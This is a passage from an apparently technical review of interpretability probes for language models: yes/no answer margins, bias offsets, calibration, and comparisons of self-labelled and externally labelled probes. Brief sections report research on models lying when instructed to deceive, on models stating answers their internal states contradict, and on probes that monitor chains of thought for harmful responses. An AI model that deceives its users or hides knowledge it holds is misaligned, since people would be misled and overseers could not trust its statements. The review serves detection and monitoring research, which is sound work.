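Villuri and colleagues measure the leaning as an offset, the mean of the margins divided by their standard deviation. In Qwen3-0.6B the offset was +4.6, and even the lowest margins were positive.

The correction replaces zero with another cut-off. Villuri and colleagues repeatedly chose the cut-off on 29 proof patterns and tested it on the remaining one, and the value was about 2.93 each time. An answer then counts as Yes only if the model gives YES a probability of at least about 95%. This change raised accuracy from 50% to 81%. The table compares it with other ways of getting a verdict from the same model.

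| Method | Correct verdicts | What it requires |
|---|---|---|
| Forced answer, cut-off at zero | 50.0% | Nothing further |
| Cut-off estimated from placeholder text | 55.9% | Nothing further |
| Cut-off fitted to labelled examples | 81.0% | External labels for other proof patterns |
| Cut-off at the median margin | 81.0% | Knowing that half the conclusions are valid |
| Four worked examples in the prompt | 81.4% | Four correct answers |
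| Externally labelled probe | 89.8% | External labels for other proof patterns |
| Extended reasoning before the answer | 90.2% | Up to 2,048 more tokens per question |

The worked examples had almost the same effect as the fitted cut-off, and for much the same reason. Villuri and colleagues compared the margins for the same 1,120 questions with and without four examples in the prompt. With the examples, the offset fell from +4.64 to +0.01 and the share of positive margins fell from 100% to 52.2%, while the AUROC barely changed, from 0.880 to 0.893. The examples seem to have shifted the margins rather than taught the model any logic. They did reorder some of the questions, since the correlation between the two rankings was 0.79.

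The offset depends on the prompt as much as on the model. Villuri and colleagues tried 90 combinations of model, wording, answer words and option order, and accuracy fell steadily as the offset moved away from zero in either direction (a rank correlation of −0.93). Beyond about two standard deviations, the answers were no better than chance. A cut-off fitted to one wording gave 77% to 83% accuracy on wordings with a similar offset, but only 63% to 75% where the offsets differed by two standard deviations. Experimenters therefore have to estimate the cut-off again when they reword the question.

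The correction made almost no difference to the accuracy of the two larger models. With the cut-off left at zero, the 8-billion-parameter model's forced answers were already 94.3% correct, compared with 94.2% after the correction. Its free responses were only 84.8% correct, but they did not always contain an answer word. The whole gain over free responses thus came from forcing a choice, which self-labelling does anyway. The 4-billion-parameter model scored 92.3% before the correction and 92.7% after it. On this task, self-labels from these two models would have needed no correction.

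### Miscalibration, misalignment and absence

Villuri and colleagues compare the AUROC of the margin with that of an externally labelled probe to distinguish three possible causes of a model's uninformative answers.

- In miscalibration, the margin ranks statements well but an offset puts nearly all of them on one side of zero. A better cut-off repairs the answers.
- In misalignment, the probe does well but the margin is near 0.5. The model has computed the verdict, but the direction u that produces the margin misses it.
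- In absence, both are low, and no linear probe finds a verdict to recover.

Self-labelling can still work if the model is miscalibrated, because its margins can provide good labels. If the model is misaligned, only external labels can be used to find the direction. If the verdict is absent, external labels would not help either.

Qwen3-0.6B was mostly miscalibrated on the logic task, with a little misalignment, since the probe's AUROC was 0.076 higher than the margin's. The gap was 0.008 in the 8-billion-parameter model. Villuri and colleagues found absence in a second task, in which an ant follows directions on a grid and the small model judges a claim about where it ends up. For paths of four to six moves, the margin had an AUROC of 0.538 and the probe 0.581. For two or three moves, the margin had 0.587 and the probe 0.704, so external labels would be considerably more useful than margins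 there.

A margin can also rank statements backwards, which a new threshold cannot fix. When Villuri and colleagues replaced YES and NO with arbitrary letters ("B" for a supported conclusion, "A" otherwise), Qwen3-4B's margin had an AUROC of 0.03 with one order of the options. Laubrock's *Represented but misread* reports a milder reversal with meaningful answer words. When asked whether German texts were written by a human or an AI, Qwen3-8B ranked newspaper articles with the equivalent of an AUROC of about 0.24. A self-labelled probe that learned these margins well would reproduce the reversal.

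The diagnosis requires some external labels, because both AUROCs measure agreement with the truth. Without them, an experimenter can see that a model has answered Yes to everything, but not whether its margins rank the statements correctly, backwards or at random. A small labelled sample would usually be enough to distinguish these three cases.

### Which way models lean

Qwen3-0.6B's larger relatives did not share its problem, but the problem was common among Laubrock's models, which had between 4 and 12 billion parameters. In 23 of 36 combinations of model and text collection, the model gave the same answer for more than 95% of the texts. The order of the answer options could matter as much as the text. OLMo 2, a 7-billion-parameter model, labeled 89% of short chat messages AI-written with one order of the two options and none of them with the other.

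Other models lean towards No. In *Acquiescence Bias in Large Language Models*, Braun (2025) gave five models questions about legal texts, first as a choice between two descriptions ("Valid" or "Void") and then as a yes-or-no question ("Is this clause valid?"). In English, all five models chose the negative option more often in the yes-or-no form, by between 31% and 203%. Llama-3.1-8B's count rose from 479 to 1,391 out of 3,394. Braun had expected the models to share the human tendency to agree with whatever a survey asks. The German and Polish results showed no consistent pattern, and Braun tested only one prompt for each form, so the size of the effect may not carry over to other wordings.

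Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Sensitivity or Criterion?*, measured models' leaning toward Yes or No on a common scale. Their questions describe a situation and a tool, such as a very dry room and a humidifier, and ask whether using the tool is wise. A fixed rule calculates how much the tool would help or harm, so zero means the same thing for every model. Of the 21 models whose cut-off they could estimate well, 18 answered Yes too rarely. Two releases of the 24-billion-parameter Mistral-Small fell on opposite sides of zero, so size did not determine the leaning. Dong and colleagues also asked reversed questions, and traced the leaning in four of 16 models mainly to a preference for the word "No". The other twelve required stronger evidence before recommending action, whether the recommendation was expressed as Yes or No.

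An experimenter therefore cannot assume which way the answers are biased, or by how much, and should check the share of Yes answers before using the answers as labels.

### Training on answers or on margins

The stored answers are often called hard labels, and the stored margins soft labels. If every hard label is Yes, there is no second class to train on. The difference-of-means method needs a mean for the No statements, and logistic regression can fit the labels by predicting Yes regardless of the hidden state. With only a few No answers, training is possible but unreliable. If a model answers Yes to 95% of 1,000 statements, the No mean is computed from only 50 statements, which may share features other than being false.

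Regression on the margin avoids this problem. The probe fits w · h + c to the margins, where c is a constant. Adding 3 to every margin adds 3 to c and leaves w, the direction the probe learns, unchanged. At the final hidden state of Qwen3-0.6B, such a regression would recover u and rank conclusions with an AUROC of 0.887, even though the hard labels from the same run could not train a probe. A cut-off is still needed to turn the probe's scores into verdicts, but not to train the probe or calculate its AUROC.

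Asking the model to state its confidence is not an adequate substitute for reading the margin. *TASR* (2026) studies models that search for documents repeatedly and must decide when to stop. When asked to rate their confidence, the models gave a rating of 5 in 96.5% of cases. A logit margin ranged from about 0 to 14.9 and separated the two classes of case by 2.75, compared with 0.07 for the stated confidence.

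A hard answer shows only whether the margin is above a cut-off, which is zero by default. Researchers can also estimate the margin itself from hard answers by moving the cut-off. *Evaluating and Recalibrating Probabilistic Classifiers from One-Bit Threshold Queries* (2026) uses a setting, offered by some commercial services, that adds a constant to the logit of a chosen token. Subtracting 2.93 from the YES logit of Qwen3-0.6B would make its answers follow the corrected cut-off, and repeating the question with different constants would narrow down the margin. Researchers who train probes rarely need this method, because anyone who can read hidden states can also read logits.

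Some training methods need two classes, and the simplest way to create them is to split the margins at the median, labelling the upper half Yes and the lower half No. For Villuri and colleagues, this worked as well as a fitted cut-off because exactly half of their conclusions were valid.

Suppose instead that only 100 of 1,000 statements are true, and that the margin ranks them perfectly. The upper half then contains all 100 true statements and 400 false ones, so a median split mislabels 40% of the statements. In general, if a fraction p of the statements is true, a median split of a perfect ranking mislabels a fraction |0.5 − p| of all the statements. If 90% of the model's forced answers were correct, using them as labels without the median split would mislabel only 10%.

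These errors also do more damage than random ones. Write μ_T for the mean hidden state of the true statements, μ_H for that of the 400 false statements with the higher margins, and μ_L for that of the 500 false statements with the lower margins. The difference-of-means direction is

(0.2 μ_T + 0.8 μ_H) − μ_L = 0.2 (μ_T − μ_L) + 0.8 (μ_H − μ_L)

Four-fifths of the weight is on a contrast between two groups of false statements. Whatever makes the model more likely to answer yes to one false statement than another, such as familiar names, may dominate the probe.

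If the experimenter knows that about 10% of the statements are true, setting the threshold at the 90th percentile solves the problem. Even overestimating the proportion as 20% would mislabel only 10% of the statements. Telling the model the proportion is less reliable. Laubrock stated in the prompt that either 20% or 80% of the texts were AI-written. Switching between the two should shift the log-odds by 2.77, but they shifted by less in the base models and by more in most of the models with further training.

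**Calibrating on neutral inputs.** Another method is to replace the statement with meaningless text, read the margin, and subtract it from the margins for real statements. This assumes that any margin left when there is nothing to judge is bias. The method suits self-labelling because it needs neither labels nor a known proportion of true statements, but it raised the accuracy of Qwen3-0.6B only to 55.9%. The estimated offset varied by two standard deviations depending on which meaningless text was used. Villuri and colleagues conclude that the bias depends on the presence of real content. This is a poor result for the method most people would try first, though it comes from only one model and one task.

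**Averaging over orders and wordings.** If listing Yes first adds o to the margin and listing it second subtracts o, averaging the two margins cancels o. Averaging does not remove a preference for the word "Yes" itself, because that preference raises the margin in both orders. Averaging hard answers helps even less, since Qwen3-0.6B answered YES to everything in both orders.

Averaging the margin over several wordings can reduce the influence of any one prompt, but each wording has its own offset, so its margins should be centred first. The averaged margin no longer corresponds to a single hidden state just before the answer. It is more natural to pair it with the hidden state at the end of a statement that comes before the question.

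Repeating the same prompt is useful when only the model's answers are available. *Knowing Is Not Telling* (2026) asked models each yes-or-no question three times at temperature zero, a setting meant to make outputs repeatable. All three runs gave the same answer in 83.6% of 396 cases, and in only 71.7% of cases for one combination of model and language.

Dropping statements with margins near the threshold should give a cleaner training set, because their labels are the most likely to be wrong, but the margins have to be centred first. All of Qwen3-0.6B's margins were positive, so the ones nearest a threshold of zero were the lowest, and they belonged to the conclusions most likely to be invalid. Dropping those would have removed the clearest negative examples. Even with centred margins, the remaining statements will be the easy ones, so the probe's performance on them may overstate how well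 it works.

For most purposes, regression on the margin is the best starting point because it makes no assumption about how many statements are true. Where the proportion of true statements is known, the result is worth comparing with a percentile split. If the margin ranks statements backwards, no cut-off or average helps.

### Statements that are neither true nor false

Forcing an answer also gives a Yes or No to statements that have no truth value or that the model has no information about. Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad built such statements from invented names in *The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models* (2025), as in "The city of Staakess is located in Marbate." They generated the names from letter sequences found in real ones and checked that the places, drugs and diseases did not exist. A model limited to Yes or No still produces a margin for the Staakess statement, and an offset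 of +4.6 would make that margin look like a confident Yes.

Ordinary truth probes have the same difficulty. Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad trained three kinds of probe for 16 models, using true and false statements, and let the probes abstain through conformal prediction. This method sets aside some labelled examples to work out which scores are typical of each class, and a probe abstains if a score is typical of neither class or of both. Scores for statements about invented things should have been typical of neither, but the probes often confidently classified these statements as true or false.

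Their alternative, sAwMIL (sparse-aware multiple-instance learning), uses the hidden states at every token to train three linear classifiers, which separate true, false and neither from the other two classes. A final step converts the three scores into probabilities that add up to 1. All the labels were external. sAwMIL classified statements better than the two-class probes and transferred better between subjects.

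Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad also report that the directions for true and false are not opposites, and infer that models do not encode truth along a single axis. The design partly explains this result. If the means of the three classes were equally far apart, training each class against the rest would give directions with a cosine of about −0.5, whereas opposite directions have a cosine of −1. The result is better evidence that the invented statements occupy a region of their own. It is harder to tell whether that region represents a lack of knowledge or just unfamiliar words, because all the invented statements contained made-up names.

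A separate region is enough to cause trouble for self-labels. Take 400 true statements, 400 false ones and 200 about invented things, and suppose the model judges the first 800 correctly and answers No to the rest. With μ_N for the mean hidden state of the invented statements, the difference-of-means direction is

μ_T − (⅔ μ_F + ⅓ μ_N) = ⅔ (μ_T − μ_F) + ⅓ (μ_T − μ_N)

A third of the weight is now on the difference between true statements and statements about unknown things, so the probe partly measures familiarity. If the model answered Yes to the invented statements, familiarity would affect the probe with the opposite sign.

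Dies, Maynard and colleagues (2025) come closest to testing this in *Epistemic Familiarity is Associated With Belief Stability in Large Language Models*. They retrained sAwMIL probes for 21 models after relabelling fictional or invented statements as true. Of the true statements that the original probes classified correctly, the new probes typically missed fewer than 2% for cities, 4% for medicines and 8% for word definitions. The models' own answers were much less stable. When the prompt began with 100 statements about invented cities, the typical model stopped calling about half of the real true statements true.

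This suggests that probes can tolerate some mislabelling of this kind, but the test is lenient. Adding examples to the "true" class is more likely to make a probe accept false statements than reject true ones, and Dies, Maynard and colleagues scored only true statements. They also chose the relabelling themselves rather than deriving it from forced answers.

Giving the model a third option as a remedy for biased yes-or-no answers introduces another bias. In *LLM Abstention Can Be a Prompt Artifact, in Addition to Genuine Uncertainty*, Ling, Liu and colleagues (2025) added "Unknown" to logic questions whose answer was either true or false. Three commercial models then chose it 34.5% of the time, and their accuracy fell by 19.8 percentage points. Replacing "Unknown" with an irrelevant word such as "Cerulean" had almost the same effect. When Ling and colleagues removed the option and repeated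 the questions that the models had answered with "Unknown", the models got about 66% of them right.

Guessing would have given 50%, which means many of the abstentions were unnecessary. But the models had answered about 79% of all the questions correctly without the option, so the ones they abstained on were harder than average. They also chose "Unknown" far more often when it was the right answer. Like a Yes label, an "Unknown" label therefore contains real information, but the model applies it with a poorly placed threshold.

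Another approach is to use a probe to identify the statements that belong in the third class. *Toward a Graded Measure of Belief Stability in Large Language Models* (Dies, Fitelson and Eliassi-Rad, 2026) treats sAwMIL's three classes as belief, disbelief and suspended belief. Instead of a universal cut-off, it sets the threshold for belief at the lowest probability of "true" among the statements the probe classifies as true. With three classes, this threshold can be as low as one third. It adapts to each model and subject, but a single borderline statement can determine it, and the probe still depends on external labels. Someone using self-labels could use the classifier to remove suspended statements before training, but would then need some labelled examples.

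## Self-labelled and externally labelled probes compared

How much a self-labelled probe can differ from an externally labelled one depends largely on how often the model is wrong. For example, if a model judges 900 of 1,000 statements correctly and its errors are split equally between true and false statements, its labels differ from the external ones on 50 true statements and 50 false ones.

| | Statement is true | Statement is false |
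|---|---|---|
| Model answers Yes | 450 | 50 |
| Model answers No | 50 | 450 |

The two probes train on identical labels for 900 of the statements and on opposite labels for the other 100.

Changing so few labels barely changes the probe. Write μ_TY for the mean hidden state of the true statements that the model accepts, μ_TN for the true ones it rejects, and μ_FY and μ_FN for the false ones. Let A = μ_TY − μ_FN and B = μ_TN − μ_FY. The difference-of-means directions are then

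external labels: (0.9 μ_TY + 0.1 μ_TN) − (0.1 μ_FY + 0.9 μ_FN) = 0.9 A + 0.1 B

self-labels: (0.9 μ_TY + 0.1 μ_FY) − (0.1 μ_TN + 0.9 μ_FN) = 0.9 A − 0.1 B

If A and B have the same length and are at right angles, these directions are only about 13 degrees apart. For a model that is 70% accurate, the weights are 0.7 and 0.3 and the angle is about 46 degrees. The comparison is therefore least informative for strong models and easy statements.

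Overall accuracy reflects little of the remaining difference between the probes. Suppose the two sets of labels agree on 900 of 1,000 statements, and both probes classify 97% of those 900 correctly. Suppose also that the externally labelled probe classifies 60 of the other 100 correctly, and the self-labelled probe 30. Their overall accuracies are then 93.3% and 90.3%, so a 30-point difference where the labels conflict becomes a 3-point difference overall.

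On the 100 disputed statements, as on the rival trials in Jayabahu's game, a probe's AUROC against the truth and its AUROC against the model's answers add up to 1, so experimenters need only one of them to tell which the probe tracks on those statements. They still have to train on all 1,000 statements, because the two sets of labels are exact opposites on the disputed ones and, used alone, those would produce the same direction with its sign reversed.

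A probe's purpose determines which result counts as success. Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad object to treating external labels as a record of what a model knows. A probe for the model's judgment should match the model's answer even when that answer differs from the external label, although this would be an error when scored against external labels.

### Studies that vary the source of the labels

Few published experiments change only the labels. Jang and colleagues included a probe fitted to the model's own verdicts, and the study of arithmetic errors compared the model's digits with the correct ones. Most other studies also change the training texts, or use labels that describe the model's behaviour but aren't forced answers.

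In *Monitoring the Internal Monologue*, Chrabąszcz, Szymczyk and colleagues (2026) studied seven reasoning models, which write out a chain of thought before they respond. They trained small non-linear probes to predict from the hidden states whether the final response would be harmful. For one training set, they put texts from existing safety datasets in a template that asked the model whether the texts were harmful, and kept the datasets' labels. For another, they used the same texts without the question. For a third, they let the model respond to prompts and had a separate classifier, WildGuard, label the responses.

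| Training data | Mean AUROC, all tokens combined | Mean AUROC, last token only |
|---|---|---|
| Texts in a question, dataset labels | 0.921 | 0.705 |
| Texts alone, dataset labels | 0.940 | 0.787 |
| Model's own chains of thought, labels for its responses | 0.960 | 0.855 |

Chrabąszcz and colleagues conclude that the template data are nearly as good as the model's own responses. With all tokens combined, that is fair for five of the models, where the gap was at most 0.026, but the gaps for the two Gemma-4 models were 0.101 and 0.117.

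The experiment does not isolate the effect of the labels. WildGuard also labelled the test responses, which favours the probes trained on its labels, and those probes were also trained on the kind of text used in the test. WildGuard's labels depend on what the model did, but they are not self-labels, because a separate system classified the behaviour as harmful or not.

A model's grades of its own answers are self-labels only if it judges the answers without seeing a reference answer. In *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models*, Vladimir Kazei had Qwen3-1.7B answer 784 questions and then mark each answer as correct, wrong or a refusal. The grading prompt included the reference answer, so the model only had to compare two texts. Its grades are therefore external labels from a small and imperfect grader.

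Kazei also had Google's Deep Research, a Gemini 3.1 Pro system with web search, regrade all the answers. It agreed with Qwen on 682 of them, or 87.0% (a Cohen's kappa of 0.78, which corrects for chance agreement). The most common disagreement, with 45 cases, was an answer that Qwen had marked correct and Deep Research marked wrong. With the new labels, the correctness probe's accuracy rose from 82.4% to 87.6%. Most of that rise comes from the change in class balance. Deep Research marked 196 answers correct, compared with Qwen's 235, so always predicting "not correct" would score 75.0% instead of 70.0%. The probe beat that baseline by 12.4 points with Qwen's labels and 12.6 with Deep Research's.

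*When Do LLMs Admit Their Mistakes?* uses a model's answers to check its other answers. Yang and Jia asked models questions such as "Name a politician who was born in New York City", then separately asked verification questions about the answer, such as where Hillary Clinton was born. They kept wrong answers only if the model's verification replies contradicted them, and correct answers only if the model got every verification question right. The replies therefore agree with the external labels on every item, which leaves the two disputed cells of the table empty. This dataset cannot show whether a probe tracks the model's replies or the external labels, but it can separate both from what the model does next.

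The models seldom retracted their wrong answers. Llama-3.1-8B retracted 26% of them in one set of questions and 15% in the other. Yang and Jia trained probes on 2,400 externally labelled answers from three other datasets, and these probes predicted retraction better than correctness. Steering along the difference-of-means direction from the same data raised retractions above 70% of all answers, and steering the opposite way cut them almost to zero. The direction found with external labels therefore controlled the model's later behaviour better than it tracked the truth, so knowing the source of a probe's labels is not enough to tell what the probe measures.

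The choice of labelled examples also matters. Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025), in *Inside-Out*, consider a probe trained on a model's own answers, labelled externally for correctness. The correct answers come mostly from questions the model can answer and the wrong ones from questions it can't, so the probe may learn to detect whether the model knows the subject rather than whether the answer is correct. If the wrong answers are invented, the model gives many of them a low probability, and the probe may learn to detect that instead. Gekhman and colleagues therefore chose questions that the model had answered correctly and sampled more responses until they found a wrong one. They did not test how much harm the other two methods would have done.

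In research on deception, labels often come from the instruction, so that every response to a prompt asking for lies counts as a lie. Jayabahu works out how often such a label matches what the model does. If honest and deceptive instructions are equally common, and the model lies at rates d_honest and d_deceptive under them, then

agreement = ½[(1 − d_honest) + d_deceptive]

If a model lies 5% of the time when told to be honest and 65% of the time when told to deceive, the agreement is 80%, and labelling responses by the instruction would mislabel a fifth of them. In Jayabahu's game, probes trained on these labels did not consistently rank the model's actual lies above its other responses.

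Replacing part of the labelling procedure can test for circularity. *Reasoning Models Know What's Important, and Encode It in Their Activations* (2026) trains probes to predict which steps in a chain of reasoning matter. It labels steps by removing them and measuring the effect, and uses gradients to choose which steps to try removing. Since gradients are computed from the model's hidden states, the probes might have been recovering the gradients. But the probes were about as accurate when the steps were chosen at random, and scored 50% with random labels, so the gradients were not responsible for the result. The measured effect of removing a step still came from the model, so choosing steps at random removes only one source of circularity.

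*Reasoning Theater* (2026) trains probes to predict the final answer that DeepSeek-R1 will give to multiple-choice questions. A probe that could combine hidden states from many tokens was 88.0% accurate, compared with 31.9% for a linear probe and 28.2% for the many-token probe with random labels. The random-label result shows that the many-token probe did not learn the task by itself. However, the probe could be predicting the correct answer rather than R1's, because the two are the same whenever R1 is right. Telling which it predicts would require its accuracy on the questions that R1 gets wrong.

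### The gap between answers and probes

Much more evidence comes from comparing externally labelled probes with the model's answers. This is indirect evidence about self-labelling, since a self-labelled probe learns to predict those answers. If an externally labelled probe is far more accurate than the answers, self-labels contain many errors that better labels would avoid.

Liu, Casper and colleagues (2023), in *Cognitive Dissonance*, made an early comparison using GPT2-XL and GPT-J, both now very old. For general yes-or-no questions (BoolQ) and factual claims (CREAK), they compared the probabilities of "true" and "false". For science questions (SciQ), they compared the probabilities of the correct answer and one wrong answer. They trained the probes with logistic regression on each dataset's training examples.

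| Dataset | Model | Answer accuracy | Probe accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| BoolQ | GPT2-XL | 61.8% | 62.9% |
| BoolQ | GPT-J | 61.8% | 62.5% |
| SciQ | GPT2-XL | 76.1% | 78.8% |
| SciQ | GPT-J | 84.1% | 88.6% |
| CREAK | GPT2-XL | 51.1% | 63.5% |
| CREAK | GPT-J | 50.4% | 71.0% |

The probes were always more accurate than the model's answers, but the difference was large only on CREAK. Some earlier authors had taken such gaps as evidence that models state things they "know" to be false. Liu, Casper and colleagues instead divided the disagreements by confidence. In "confabulation", the model gives a confident wrong answer while the probe is uncertain. In "deception", both are confident and only the probe is right. They also found "heterogeneity", where the answers are more accurate on some questions and the probes on others. "Deception" was common only on CREAK, where the probes also made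 many errors. On BoolQ and SciQ, the answer was right and the probe wrong almost as often as the reverse.

A weighted average of the two probabilities was more accurate than the probe alone in four of the six cases, reaching 90.5% for GPT-J on SciQ. This means the answers contained some information that the linear probe missed, so external labels do not simply give a better version of the same signal.

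The CREAK result may partly reflect a poor prompt. Liu, Casper and colleagues used one wording per experiment and thought a better one probably existed, especially for CREAK. A large offset would also produce an accuracy of about 50%, though the margins may have been uninformative as well.

Gekhman and colleagues designed a stricter test. For each of about 1,700 questions about spouses, authors, manufacturers and record labels, they sampled 1,000 answers from a model and added the reference answer if it was missing. They measured how often each score ranked a correct answer above an incorrect one to the same question, which resembles calculating AUROC separately for each question. The scores were the output of a linear probe, the probability of generating the answer (with and without a correction for its length), and P(True), calculated from a forced choice between "correct" and "incorrect".

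The probe did best for all three models and all four kinds of question. On average, it scored 40% higher than P(True), which was always the next best method. The gain ranged from 14% in Llama-3-8B to 57% in Gemma-2-9B. For example, one question asked which company made the Volvo B58, a bus whose name resembles that of a BMW engine. Gemma's P(True) was 0.980 for both "Volvo Buses" and "BMW Group", while the probe gave them 0.465 and 0.065.

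An offset cannot explain this gap, because it leaves the ranking of answers unchanged. The model's self-labels would have been poor at any threshold, at least for Gemma on these obscure facts.

The comparison was still unequal, because the probe learned from 2,000 questions with labelled answers while the model answered without examples. Some of the probe's advantage may therefore come from what it learned about the task, such as what distinguishes correct record labels from wrong ones. Gekhman and colleagues kept test facts out of the training data, but the training and test questions covered the same four relations. Training the probe on half as many questions gave almost the same result.

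Other comparisons are more equal. Liu, Casper and colleagues fine-tuned GPT2-XL on labelled questions and answers. Its answers were 6.9% more accurate than the original model's probe on SciQ and 4.0% more accurate on CREAK, though the probe was 1.7% more accurate on BoolQ. This shows that access to labels can matter more than access to hidden states, but not that the original output contained the same information, because fine-tuning changes the model. In experiments by Haller and colleagues, P(True) from Llama 3.1 8B Instruct also performed as well as probes, with six examples in the prompt.

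An easier remedy is to fit a simple classifier to the model's output, using the same labels as the probe. *Confidence Without Cause* (2026) does this for probes that predict when shortcuts in physics questions will affect a model's answers. The hidden-state probe had an AUROC of 0.760. Querying the model twice reached 0.668, and asking another language model to judge without examples reached 0.480, slightly below guessing. A classifier fitted to the entropy of the model's output, a measure of its uncertainty, reached 0.727. The probe's lead over this classifier was 0.033, with a 95% interval from −0.074 to 0.141. Fitting a classifier to the output therefore removed most of the probe's lead over the unfitted methods, though with only 135 families of questions, the experiment could not rule out a useful advantage for the probe.

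### Whether a probe reads the model or the text

Hidden states contain information about the text as well as about the model's judgment. A probe may succeed by detecting words that correlate with its labels, which a classifier could do without the model. Garg (2026), in *How High Is 0.6?*, calls the score available from simple features of the text a floor and the best score possible from the full input a ceiling. The share of the remaining range that a probe recovers is

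(probe score − floor) / (ceiling − floor)

Garg applied this to Marks and Tegmark's truth probes, using counts of short sequences of letters and words as the text features. The floor was near chance for most of their datasets, but it was 0.97 to 0.99 for comparisons of numbers, where the wording almost determines the answer. A high probe score on those comparisons is therefore weak evidence about the model. Transfer was much better evidence. A text classifier trained on the comparisons was 49% accurate on Spanish–English translations, while the published probes were 97% accurate. With the ceiling set to 1, the probes recovered (0.97 − 0.49) / (1 − 0.49) = 94% of the available range.

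Self-labels need their own floor because the wording of a sentence can predict a model's answers better than it predicts the truth. Suppose a model rejects every sentence containing "not" and accepts every other one, and half of each kind are true. The word "not" then predicts the self-labels perfectly but predicts the truth no better than guessing. A self-labelled probe with an AUROC of 1 would have recovered nothing beyond the text, even though the floor for external labels was 0.5. The ceiling for self-labels is 1 because the input determines the model's logits.

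Kazei compared probes with four classifiers that used only the question and its category. Labels for behaviour did not always reveal more about the model than labels for correctness. On his own questions, the probe beat the text classifiers at telling refusals from wrong answers by 7.4 percentage points for Qwen3-1.7B and 16.3 for Gemma 2 2B, but only 2.2 for Llama 3.2 3B. On two other question sets, the correctness probe beat them by 24.9 and 21.3 points for Llama, compared with 4.4 and 9.6 for Qwen3-1.7B. Llama's size does not explain this advantage, because the lead on the first set was only 5.8 points for Qwen3-4B, which is larger than Llama. Kazei suggests that the cause is a stage of Llama 3's training that teaches the model to refuse questions it tends to get wrong.

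Sometimes a rule based on one feature of the text scores higher than either probe. *Effectiveness of Hidden-State Probes for Localizing Reasoning Failures* (2026) compares a probe trained on whether the final answer was correct with a probe trained on a different target, called value. The value probe scored higher, but in all 20 runs both scored below a simple rule based on length. Comparing only the two label sources would not have shown this. It is also hard to attribute the value probe's higher score to its target, because there is no record of which reasoning traces the other probe was trained on.

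**Labels derived from hidden states.** *Can LLMs Introspect?* (Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel, 2026) examines experiments in which language models learn to predict labels computed from their own hidden states. The original researchers had trained a probe to detect ethical violations in sentences such as "I told my baby I hated her when she cried". They split the probe's scores into two classes, put labelled sentences in the model's prompt, and asked the model to label new ones. They took success as evidence that the model could monitor its internal states.

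A model could also succeed by detecting that one class contained ethical violations. Singh and colleagues therefore shuffled the ethical labels before training the probe, which produced an arbitrary direction in the hidden states. The models' accuracy fell close to that of always choosing the more common class. In a second version, the labels came from the direction along which the hidden states varied most. A linear classifier given only the average of the input embeddings (the vectors before the first layer) predicted those labels about as well as the language model did.

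Their third test is less convincing. Its labels indicate whether a model's hidden states favour a fact it has learned or a contradictory one from the prompt. Classifiers using only the embeddings of the names involved matched or beat the models' predictions in most comparisons. But for the label measuring the strength of the contradictory fact, neither the classifiers nor the models did better than always choosing the most common class.

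Forced answers differ from these labels, but the criticism applies to them too. If averaged embeddings predict the forced answers as well as the hidden states at layer 16 do, the probe gives no evidence that the model has computed a judgment by that layer.

**Hidden states from another model.** A simple text classifier is a weak baseline, because language models extract far more from a question than word counts. In *Masked by Consensus*, Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues (2026) used a stronger one. They trained linear probes to predict whether a model would answer a question correctly, either from its own hidden states or from those of another model reading the same question. The models were Qwen-2.5-7B, Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-9B. They also compared against an embedding model, which turns texts into vectors for tasks such as search.

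On complete test sets, probes on a model's own hidden states did not consistently predict its success better than probes on other models' hidden states. The two kinds of probe did equally well on mathematics for all three models, and on factual questions for two of them. But pairs of models were both right or both wrong on about 80% of factual questions and 75% of mathematical ones, so a probe on Gemma's hidden states could predict Llama's success by predicting Gemma's.

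Ashuach and colleagues then tested the same probes only on questions that one model got right and the other got wrong. A model's own hidden states now had an advantage of about 5% on factual questions, statistically significant in all nine combinations of model and dataset, but still had none on mathematics. The factual advantage grew from the early-to-middle layers onwards, which would fit a model gradually retrieving facts that the other has not learned. The probes used hidden states from the end of the question, before the model had worked anything out, which may be why mathematics showed no advantage.

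The advantage is real but small, and all the probes did much worse on the disputed questions than on the full test sets. An experimenter could use the same design for self-labels by training one probe to predict a model's forced answers from its own hidden states and another to predict the same answers from a second model's hidden states, then comparing the probes on the statements that the two models answer differently. If the first probe did no better there, it would probably be tracking how language models in general respond to statements.

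### What a fair comparison requires

The two probes should use the same statements, hidden states and fitting method, with equal numbers of positive and negative examples under each kind of label. Changing the labels usually changes the class balance, as it did in Kazei's regrading, so the examples need some resampling. The experimenter should choose the layer using separate data. Kazei notes that comparing the best of 29 layers with the best of four text classifiers gives the probe a small advantage even when there is no signal.

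The test set needs enough disputed statements, meaning those where the model's answer differs from the external label. With 100 of them, the standard error of a probe's accuracy is about 5 percentage points. Halving that error takes 400 disputed statements, and a model that is 90% accurate would have to answer about 4,000 statements to produce that many. Testing both probes on the same statements and analysing the differences statement by statement usually makes the comparison more precise.

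Scores for the two disputed cells should appear separately. A probe that calls every disputed statement true is right about all the true statements the model rejected and wrong about all the false ones the model accepted. If the cells are the same size, its average accuracy is 50%, the same as random guessing. Jayabahu similarly recommends reporting separately, for each true label, how reliably a model behaves as instructed.

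External labels need more checking than their overall error rate suggests, because their errors are concentrated among the disputed statements. Suppose 2% of the external labels in the opening example are wrong, spread evenly over the 1,000 statements. About 18 of these errors fall on statements the model judged correctly and make them look disputed, while two fall on the model's errors and make them look undisputed. Of the 116 statements that now appear disputed, 18, or 16%, appear so only because the external label is wrong. A self-labelled probe that agrees with the model on those 18 is right but is scored as wrong. Error rates of this size are realistic. An automated audit of 400 of Kazei's questions flagged 22 as having a wrong reference answer or a false premise, though nobody had checked its findings.

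The baselines should have access to the same labels as the probe. For an externally labelled probe, they include a classifier fitted to the margin, a text classifier and a probe on another model's hidden states. A self-labelled probe needs the text classifier and the other-model probe, both trained on the self-labels. The margin already determines the model's answers, so it isn't needed as a baseline for predicting them, but it is the baseline to beat when the target is truth. Garg recommends choosing baselines before looking at the probe's results and, where no single one is obviously right, reporting several that use progressively more of the input.

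## Directions from gradients of the model's answer

Researchers can also get a direction from a model's answer without fitting a classifier. Because the model computes the margin from its hidden states, they can use calculus to find the small change to any one hidden state that would raise the margin fastest. The direction of that change is the gradient direction. The calculation needs no labels, and it is the same whether the model answers Yes or No, correctly or incorrectly.

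### Differentiating the margin

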